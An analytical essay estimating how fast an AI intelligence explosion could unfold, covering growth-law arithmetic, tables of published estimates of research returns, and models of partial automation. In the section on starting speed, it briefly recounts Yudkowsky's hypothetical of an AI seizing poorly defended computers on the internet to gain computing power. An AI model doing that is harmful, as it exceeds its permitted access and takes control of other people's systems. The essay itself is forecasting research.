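Christiano agrees that the feedback loop leads to runaway growth. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how long progress stays moderate first, and the growth law shows why this could be a long time. Suppose q is 0.8, which is clearly explosive, and the first doubling takes a year. The first twelve doublings then take about 56 months, and the thirteenth is the first to take less than a month. An explosion that starts this slowly spends years at speeds people would call moderate, and this doesn't require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

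Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed Christiano's 2018 essay. Yudkowsky granted that there is always some precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but nothing like 10% of our impact on the world. In the essay, Christiano had explained this gap by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science and technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he expected them to pick up such gains as they go. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring ability in many new fields at once.

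If he is right, a jump is possible, but a bound requires it to be unavoidable. The chimpanzee comparison also doesn't imply that the jump would take only days or weeks. Alexander notes that humans took about seven million years to diverge from chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research is roughly a year. He calls this comparison forced, and he ended up thinking the chimpanzee case deserves little weight.

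The record since then fits Christiano's sequence fairly well. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Progress had not stalled, and software had not started doubling within hours. Yudkowsky could reply that his argument doesn't apply yet because people still do part of the research. That is true of the second interval, from full automation to superintelligence, but it also means that the argument can't bound the first interval, before full automation. People still disagree about where self-improvement will lead. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that it is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

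### What simple models produce

Another reply is that explicit models rarely behave as Yudkowsky expected. According to the wiki page on the narrow-window argument, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, observed that mathematical models of takeoff typically produce a soft takeoff. Davidson's model is an example, with a median takeoff of about three years.

Some models produce an abrupt rise. Maxwell tried to write down the "chain of differential equations" that Yudkowsky mentioned, using two quantities, the AI's ability to think and its knowledge of how to improve thinking. Each grows at a rate proportional to both. Maxwell found a sudden and extremely sharp takeoff for a variety of settings.

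In the simplest case, where the two quantities are equal and grow together, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is Solomonoff's series again, so the whole explosion takes twice as long as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes ten years, the explosion takes twenty. The growth curve looks almost flat for most of that time and nearly vertical at the end, so a takeoff can be long even if its curve is sharp.

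There is also a reason to expect q to be close to 1, where feedback is proportional to the level already reached and growth is close to steady exponential. In a discussion of his toy model in *Takeoff Speed*, Roth agreed that proportional feedback is more plausible if each breakthrough multiplies performance instead of adding a fixed amount. Many AI improvements are multiplicative, such as a training method that halves the computing power needed. Diminishing returns can still pull q away from 1.

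### How wide is the keyhole?

If the first of twenty doublings (about a millionfold improvement in all) takes six months, the formula for total time gives a moderate takeoff for every q from about 0.67 to 1.10. Moderate here means between 1.5 and 30 years, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's contrast between weeks or hours and years or decades. The middle column below shows the results, and the last column repeats the calculation for a first doubling of eleven days.

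| q | Total time if the first doubling takes 6 months | Total time if the first doubling takes 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 3 weeks |
| 0.67 | 1.5 years | 5 weeks |
| 0.8 | 2.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 0.9 | 4.4 years | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 10 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.1 | 29 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.2 | 93 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 3,300 years | 208 years |

This band is fairly wide. At its lower end, each doubling takes a third less time than the one before, and at its upper end, each takes a tenth more. If λ is 1, the band covers every r from about 0.9 to 2.4. It includes both central estimates from the previous section, since Chan and colleagues' exponents give a q of 0.76 and Forethought's medians give 0.97. If "moderate" means only five to twenty years, the band narrows to q between about 0.92 and 1.07, which still includes Forethought's value.

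The range of q that gives a moderate takeoff seemed narrow because the argument implicitly assumes infinitely many doublings, which take a finite total time if q is below 1 and an infinite time otherwise. Differences in q compound much less over twenty doublings. Even over a hundred doublings, an improvement by a factor of about 10^30, every q from 0.67 to 0.98 gives a moderate takeoff if the first doubling takes six months.

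Even strong feedback shortens takeoff surprisingly little. If Yudkowsky's reading of evolution applies fully to AI and improvements never get harder to find, β is 0. With λ equal to 1, q is then 0.5, and the whole takeoff lasts one year, twice as long as its first doubling. In Forethought's version, where extra labour speeds up only part of the research, the lowest possible q is 2^(−p). With p at 0.3, that is 0.81, and the twenty doublings take at least 2.6 years however high r is. In any model, twenty doublings take at least as long as the first one.

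### The defence from starting speed

A defender of the argument can reply that six months is far too long for the first doubling. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a fast start. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its work only tenfold, but each later improvement would then run on far more hardware.

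He also asked, in a passage Alexander quotes, what would happen if minds ran a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange to expect them to take as long as people do to design the next generation of computers. Alexander adds that at such speeds other inputs would probably determine how fast progress went.

These examples are hypothetical, but the arithmetic supports the defender's point. The eleven days in the table are Forethought's median case for the first doubling after full automation. Shortening the first doubling from six months to eleven days makes every takeoff in the table about one-sixteenth as long. The range of q that gave takeoffs of 1.5 to 30 years now gives takeoffs of five weeks to less than two years.

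The moderate band still exists, but it now runs from a q of about 1.08 to about 1.34, where each doubling takes noticeably longer than the last. With p at 0.3, that means an r between about 0.4 and 0.7. To guarantee twenty doublings within eighteen months, a defender would therefore have to show that r stays above roughly 0.7 and that research really starts that fast. The supposedly unlikely case of perfect balance, where q is exactly 1, no longer matters much. In that case, takeoff lasts ten years if the first doubling takes six months, but only seven and a half months if it takes eleven days.

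## How high are the returns to software research?

For a time limit to hold however far AI has to improve, r must stay above 1 by some margin. A lower r can be enough if the limit only has to cover a known amount of improvement. Published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their error ranges include 1.

Equivalently, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That is twice as much if r is 1, about 1.6 times if r is 1.4, and about 2.7 times if r is 0.7.

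### Counting doublings at one company

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input, which works as long as both have been growing steadily.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, collected figures for OpenAI in the years after it released ChatGPT. Each year, the efficiency of training language models was roughly tripling (about 1.6 doublings) and OpenAI's staff was growing about 2.3-fold (1.2 doublings). If staff were the only research input, r would be about 1.3.

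But researchers also need computers for their experiments, and OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.9 doublings. Ho and Whitfill weighted the two inputs by their shares of the research budget, about two thirds for computing and one third for people, reasoning that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. With this weighting, research input grew by nearly 1.7 doublings a year, and r falls to about 0.96. The estimate of r for OpenAI over the same years is therefore above or below 1 depending on whether research input includes computing power.

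### A chess program and four single data points

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, say this simple division is good only for rough estimates. They also describe methods that fit the growth law to a whole data series, treating progress as a trend with random fluctuations and occasional jumps. Those methods need detailed records of both research and results, which few fields have.

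The chess program Stockfish is an exception. Its developers publish frequent updates and estimate how many rating points each one adds. Erdil and colleagues converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research input by the number of tests of proposed changes. Epoch AI, where they worked, reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, or a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. At 0.83, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much work as the last.

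Epoch AI gives its estimate from Stockfish, a chess program, more weight than its others because the data are better. Still, a chess program has a single, easily measured goal, while AI research has many. Stockfish's largest jump came in 2020, when developers added neural networks, an idea from outside computer chess. The count of chess tests leaves out the work of developing that idea, which makes the returns to chess research look higher than they were.

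For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate to measure progress. They combined it with the number of people publishing papers in the field and a deliberately vague starting guess about r. Forethought lists the central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a common method of optimisation. None was significantly above 1. Nobody can check whether the growth law fits with a single data point per field.

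These values are high by the standards of other research. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate of 0.32 and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Forethought puts the historical r for computer hardware at about 7, though it thinks this may be somewhat too high. An r above 1 is therefore not unusual in computing, but these comparisons can't establish whether r for software is 1.2 or 0.9.

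Erdil and colleagues also warn that before relying on a measure of research input, we should at least be able to show that progress depends on it. They found that often no available measure passes this test. Data too noisy to show that research effort matters cannot establish a minimum for r.

### Estimates for AI since 2025

Ho and Whitfill applied the paper-counting method to three fields of AI, and the seventeen-month calculation uses their results. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. They concede that their estimates of the separate exponents are unrealistic, since λ comes out above 1, but hope that their ratio is more reliable.

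In March 2025, Forethought estimated r from several kinds of evidence and adjusted the result by judgement. Besides the computer vision estimate, it used a survey of algorithms of all kinds, whose median efficiency improved by 28% a year on large problems. Comparing that with the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which grew by about 7% a year over several decades, suggests an r of around 4. Forethought then allowed up to a doubling of r for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities. Its best guess was 1 to 4, which it cut to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing.

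The newest estimate is from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which puts r at 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI rather than training it. The paper also lists Forethought's later estimate, which has a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2, the figure used in the takeoff calculations above.

| What the estimate covers | Central r | Range | Source |
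|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision, 2024 estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
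| AI software on fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Forethought, in Tadepalli |
| Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals where the source specifies a level. They reflect only the uncertainty within each method, so they would be too narrow if the method were wrong. Even if the method is right, the language-model interval leaves about a 5% chance that r is below 1.07. The rows also aren't independent, because Forethought's 1.2 is based on computer vision and so doesn't count as separate support for the rows above it.

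### The threefold cut

Ho and Whitfill doubt that their central values would apply to a software intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers would rise sharply while the computing power available for experiments stayed the same. In their baseline case, a 1% increase in research labour with fixed computing power raises research output by only a third of a percent. The effective r is then a third of the estimate, so 1.2 becomes 0.4 and 1.9 becomes 0.63. Even the upper end of the interval for language models falls to 1.07.

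The size of the reduction depends on computing's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts computing's share at 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff and included staff equity and a wider set of research costs, and they used the midpoint of the two figures. Forethought uses 50%, and its estimate of 1.2 already includes the reduction, so reducing it again would count the same bottleneck twice.

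The baseline case assumes that labour can partly make up for missing computing power. If it can't, research output will follow the supply of computing power and no value of r will produce an explosion. If labour can make up for it easily, the cut is too large. The evidence doesn't settle this, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) got opposite answers from two versions of its model.

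### Is the loop already strong enough?

All these estimates are meant to predict what will happen after full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead ask how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in AI capability from better software, and the gain in research output from more capable AI. Progress can accelerate without more people or hardware if the product is above 1.

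They estimate r, the return to research, as before, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many AI tests. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research output, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

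The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research output by a little under 50%, rather than the 100% needed.

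Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from the engineers' own reports, and speeding up engineering doesn't speed up everything else in research. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year in which each point probably became more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. A low figure now is also weak evidence about the period after full automation, when people no longer limit the gains from better AI.

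### Why the estimates are so loose

The biggest uncertainty is how fast software improves. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency have error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The gain is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, and tests of AI become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. Many calculations also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption alone could have made one growth estimate up to nine times too high.

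The author's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. If we still assume that OpenAI's research input grows by nearly 1.7 doublings a year, r is 0.6 at the bottom of that range, 2.0 at the best guess and 3.4 at the top. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, changing the rate of software improvement from threefold to tenfold a year, with everything else the same, lowers the threshold from 15% per point to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

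Research input is no easier to measure. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to estimate the returns to research on lighting, where falling prices are well documented. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team gave up because they couldn't construct a series that covered all the relevant research, from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI has the same problem. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that owes much to computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the relevant work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that labour and computing power have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

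Accounting for other omissions would lower r. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their main calculation because they don't know how much money it represents and their figure for software progress comes from 2024. If AI labour has become a large part of research, research input is growing much faster than threefold, and the same rate of software progress implies a lower r.

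### Gains that may depend on growing computers

All the estimates for AI come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computers. Since labour and computing power rose together, it is hard to tell from the data how much progress each one caused. Some of what looks like a return to research may be a return to larger training runs.

Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes, suggest how this could happen. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times as large. Extending the trend to the scale of the largest recent models gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold since the LSTM. Most of that gain comes from the transformer itself and from one later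 correction to the balance between model size and training data.

If that is right, companies gained much of their efficiency by using two ideas at ever larger scales, and the gains would slow if training runs stopped growing. The researchers whose work coincided with those gains would have contributed less than the estimates of r imply. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating their results by five orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were looking for such ideas. With fixed hardware, AI researchers could look for ideas that work at the scale they have.

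Better training data may account for much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. Epoch AI doubts that design changes could explain a gain that large. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay outside companies for more. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025. Counts of AI researchers leave out most of the people who do this data work. If AI can create useful exercises for its own successors, improvement through data can continue without those people. Otherwise, an r that includes these gains is too high for fully automated research.

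### Will AI researchers get human returns?

A value of r from human research also applies to research by AIs only if adding AI researchers has about the same effect as adding people. Cunningham and colleagues report an early test by METR in which AI agents and people tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The human work cost about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

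The AI seems to have quickly used up the improvements it could find. But this was a single run with the models of mid-2026, and it tested what happens when one model keeps working, while r after full automation depends on a succession of models. The next model might find many of the improvements its predecessor missed.

### Smarter researchers, not only more of them

The best argument that estimates of r are too low is that most of them leave out improvements in the quality of AI researchers. They define progress as getting the same result with less computing power, which makes each AI cheaper to run but no smarter. Forethought points out that turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made the model far more useful in conversation, and no one knows how to quantify this gain. Forethought thinks new capabilities have mattered much more than efficiency alone.

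Figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of what greater intelligence is worth. Studies of how well extra running time can replace extra training imply that one point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies of a model. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which would then be worth between two and four times as many copies. Chan and colleagues assume exactly two in their formula. At the top of the range, software progress expands the workforce almost twice as fast as they assume, which has the same effect on the threshold as nearly doubling r.

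This doesn't establish a higher minimum, because the bottom of the range matches the usual assumption. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the figures are out of date and come from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and models. If we measure software by how intelligent AI is, we have to measure its progress the same way. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r again.

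### Why an average is not enough

A bound requires the lowest value that r takes before takeoff ends, but even a perfect estimate of r from the past decade would only be an average. Forethought sees no good reason why the effective limits of software would be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can automate research, but r could fall long before software reaches those limits.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one way in which r could fall early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%, and making it a million times as efficient reduces the total by only about 50%. Progress would accelerate at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. An observer who measured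 r during the acceleration would get a high value that would soon fall.

The measured progress might also be too narrow. AI could get much better at tasks with quick, checkable answers, including optimising algorithms, without improving as much at anything else. Software efficiency would then accelerate, with r above 1, while AI remained well short of superintelligence. That acceleration would not be enough for a takeoff whose end point is AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

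### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing records and should run experiments instead. One experiment would separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Another would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their progress. A third would test whether algorithms that do better in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. At the largest scale, this test would require as much computing power as training a leading model.

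As a cheap substitute for the randomised budgets, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Such data could reduce disagreement about the current value of r. Finding out whether r stays as high after full automation would require measurements from that period, when a takeoff might already be well under way.

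### What the published ranges allow

The language-model interval is the most favourable evidence for a bound because it lies entirely above 1. We can convert it into a time by taking the 4.5-month first doubling from the seventeen-month calculation and setting λ to 1. Any number of doublings then takes less than a year if r is 3.21, or less than about eight and a half years if r is 1.07. An eightfold initial speed-up would shorten the longer time to about thirteen months, a respectable bound. But these figures don't account for experimental computing power being fixed. With Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut, even the central estimate for language models is well below 1, and the total time grows without limit as doublings are added.

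Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 does include that allowance. If the first doubling takes eleven days and p is 0.3, as before, twenty doublings take about eleven weeks when r is 3.6 but nearly 44 years when r is 0.4. The slow case would still have about eight doublings in the first year, which would look impressive, but the twentieth doubling alone would take almost twelve years.

A faster start could in principle make up for such a low r. But full automation would have to make software progress about 350 times as fast as before to guarantee twenty doublings within a year at an r of 0.4, and Forethought's range for the initial speed-up goes up to only 32.

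## How does the time it takes to automate research affect takeoff speed?

The calculations so far start when AI can already do all AI research, so they leave out the period in which AI goes from automating some of the research to automating all of it. The length of that period also affects the one after full automation, because partly automated research moves faster and finds some of the easier improvements before full automation.

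### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 framework estimates the length of the first interval by dividing a gap in effective compute by the rate at which effective compute grows. The gap is between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all, and the rate is the yearly growth in the effective compute of the largest training run. Both are measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold gap is four orders of magnitude.

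Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, work through three cases.

| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The median speed is based on the previous decade, when effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending on computing contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing 0.1. Davidson expected the contribution from spending to fall to 0.3 during takeoff, and AI to help double the other two to 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.

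The aggressive case combines a small gap with a high speed, and the conservative case combines a large gap with a low speed. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, explains why gap size and speed should be linked in this way. If full automation is easy to reach, the gap is small, and companies start to cross it while their largest training runs still use a small fraction of the world's chips. They can then cross much of the gap just by using a larger fraction. If full automation is hard to reach, they will probably already be using a large fraction before AI reaches the 20% mark.

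The gap is much harder to estimate than the speed. Davidson guessed that two more improvements as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, each about 300-fold, might be enough to cross it, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brains suggest only one or two. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points if that relationship held. But AI might learn the first 20% of tasks from exercises that take seconds and need month-long exercises to learn the rest, which alone would make the gap more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson's range of one to eight summarises such analogies, none of which establishes a maximum.

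### Testing the ten-year claim

Davidson claims that takeoff will last at most ten years unless full automation is very hard. His argument has the same form as the train example. If the gap is at most G orders of magnitude and effective compute always grows by at least v orders of magnitude a year, the first interval lasts at most G/v years. At the previous decade's pace, AI would cover ten orders of magnitude in ten years, which is more than even the conservative case assumes. G/v is a real upper bound, but its size depends on which values of G and v we can defend.

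Closing a gap of eight within ten years requires a pace, v, of at least 0.8 a year. The previous decade's pace was fast enough, at 1, but half of it came from spending that rose about tenfold every two years, which can't go on for long. Without that growth, the pace would have been 0.5, and closing any gap above five would take more than ten years. The claim therefore assumes that something else, such as AI's own help with research, will replace the growth in spending.

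Recent progress makes the claim easier to defend. Forethought estimates that effective compute has been doubling every three months, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. If the pace never falls below that, AI will cross a gap of eight orders of magnitude in less than seven years.

The exception for very hard automation is more of a problem, because nobody knows how hard full automation is until someone achieves it. Davidson's report does give one limit on the gap, which can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to full automation. Davidson judged that scaling up the best AI of the time 300-fold, to about 10^27 operations, would still fall short of the 20% mark. If full automation takes 10^36 operations, the median estimate, the gap must then be under nine orders of magnitude. This limit tightens as AI improves, but the true requirement was as likely to be above the median as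 below it, and at 10^38 operations the limit would be eleven orders of magnitude.

The claim is also weaker for AI research than for the whole economy. AI research is probably easier to automate than most other work, so AI can do 20% of research tasks earlier, when there is less AI labour to speed up progress. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated about a 30% chance that going from 20% to full automation of AI research would take more than ten years. In the full report's simulations, it took more than thirty years in one run in a hundred.

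These probabilities are now mainly of historical interest. When Davidson published them in 2023, he thought that AI could not readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks. His model assumed that the efficiency of the relevant training algorithms doubled only every two and a half years, and its median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, which implies a much shorter first interval than Davidson's median of five years for research tasks.

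### How partial automation speeds up the rest

Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. The people who used to do them can move to the other half, which doubles the human effort on each remaining task. If AI does its half at least as well as people did, total research output doubles. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x).

The gain is larger if AI does far more work on its tasks than people did, since extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. Under Davidson's best guess about how much it can make up, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the fraction of tasks automated. Automating 20% of the tasks would therefore multiply output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

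We can use the lower figure to estimate the effect on the whole gap. Suppose that the automated share, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as AI crosses the gap, and that progress speeds up in proportion to research output. The time spent on each part of the gap is then proportional to 1 − x, which averages 0.4, so the crossing takes 40% as long as it would without automation. Davidson's much more detailed model gave a similar result in its best-guess scenario, where automation cut the crossing time by a factor of about 2.5, from twelve years to five.

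In the simple version, the first half of the gap takes three quarters of the time, because research has barely sped up by then. Even if the last few tasks take a lot of research to automate, that research could go quickly, because once AI does 95% of the work, research output is at least twenty times what people alone would produce.

Automating a fraction x of research tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − x) only if people can move to the tasks that are left. If those tasks require a rare skill, such as judging which research direction is worth a year of a company's computing power, engineers who used to write code may be little help. Output would then rise by a factor of less than 1/(1 − x), and in the worst case automating 95% of tasks would not speed up the remaining 5% at all. A bounding argument therefore can't use a twentyfold increase as a minimum without evidence that researchers can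 change tasks this easily.

### How partial automation uses up easy gains

Davidson cautions that these figures describe only the immediate boost. Faster research also reaches the harder problems sooner, which slows progress. The growth law shows how much this could matter by the time AI does all the research.

With Forethought's median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling of software slows further progress by about 16% if the research workforce stays the same. If AI took over all research overnight and multiplied the workforce by about a thousand, the pace would rise eightfold, which is Forethought's median for the initial speed-up. If automation instead happened gradually and software doubled four times along the way, the same thousandfold workforce would make progress four times as fast as at the start. After eight doublings, it would be twice as fast.

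When research takes longer to automate, the jump in speed at full automation tends to be smaller, because part of the speed-up has already arrived and diminishing returns have cancelled another part. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists the suddenness of the transition and the initial speed-up as separate questions, but the answers are linked. If full automation turns out to need many more doublings of software than expected, it takes longer to reach, and progress after it starts more slowly. A worst-case limit on the whole takeoff has to allow for both effects together.

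### When people always do some of the research

Some research tasks might resist automation for a very long time. Tadepalli finds that AI progress could still explode in that case if AI takes over the remaining work fast enough.

In this model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of computer chips do the research. Tadepalli calls the share of tasks that AI can do "capability". "Efficiency" is how much work each chip does on those tasks and how well it does them. Both rise as AI improves, but the automated share never reaches 100%.

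Research output has two ceilings. It can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. Even with unlimited AI labour, it also can't exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the automated share, and σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Davidson's formula with the exponent 3 is the same ceiling with σ at two thirds. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, so unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold when AI does half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it does 90%.

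For progress to keep accelerating, both ceilings have to rise fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. With λ and β from the growth law, this gives two conditions:

- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks falls by μ%.

Rapid progress in either efficiency or capability can't make up for slow progress in the other. If only the efficiency condition holds, AI keeps getting better at its own tasks, but research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be split across all of it, so the number of automated researchers grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

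Tadepalli estimates both sides from recent growth rates. The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 from the previous section, which is about 1.33 yearly doublings of efficiency divided by 1.24 yearly doublings of research staff.

To calculate the capability return, we need to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking, which nobody measures directly. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If we know how research hours are divided between short and long tasks, we can calculate how much more of the work AI can do as the horizon grows. In METR's test tasks, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon had been doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs.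 On these figures, software progress alone halves the human-only share about 1.67 times a year. Dividing by 1 − σ and by the growth of research staff gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

An explosion occurs in 49% of the model's simulations when all the inputs vary. In another 37%, the capability condition holds but the efficiency condition fails, which prevents an explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

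### How much this model helps a bound

Tadepalli's result removes one objection to a fast takeoff, since a few hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an explosion. But the capability return of 3.45 is less certain than its precision suggests, because the 60% figure behind it comes from only fifteen tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli's method includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon covers only about 30% of the remaining work, and the return drops to about 1.4. Assuming that work on one task can't replace work on another at all would, on its own, lower the return to about 1.3. With both changes, it is about 0.5 and the condition fails.

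Even if both conditions hold, the explosion could be slow. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines how much progress accelerates. With an efficiency return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated effort, raises the pace of progress by only about 5%. A tenfold acceleration would take about 47 such doublings, during which AI would become at least a million billion times as efficient. Software might reach its effective limits long before that. Progress could accelerate more sharply at first, while people's tasks are still the main bottleneck and AI is quickly taking them over, but we could not infer from this how long the sharper acceleration would last.

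Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. The model also omits the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research, which makes an explosion look harder than it may be. Tadepalli says the model is unsuitable for studying what happens after full automation, so it can't be used to set a limit on the second interval.

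### Adding chips and money

A longer first interval gives other feedback loops time to contribute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

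In their simple simulation, automating software research completely and other fields by just 5% leads to a singularity within six years. Here, a singularity means that quantities such as output and automated research labour become infinite in the model. As in Tadepalli's model, tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation therefore affects both whether an explosion happens and when it starts.

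Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give software feedback alone about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress if people don't slow it down. Their estimate rises to about 75% when chip design is added, and to about 90% when chip production is added as well.

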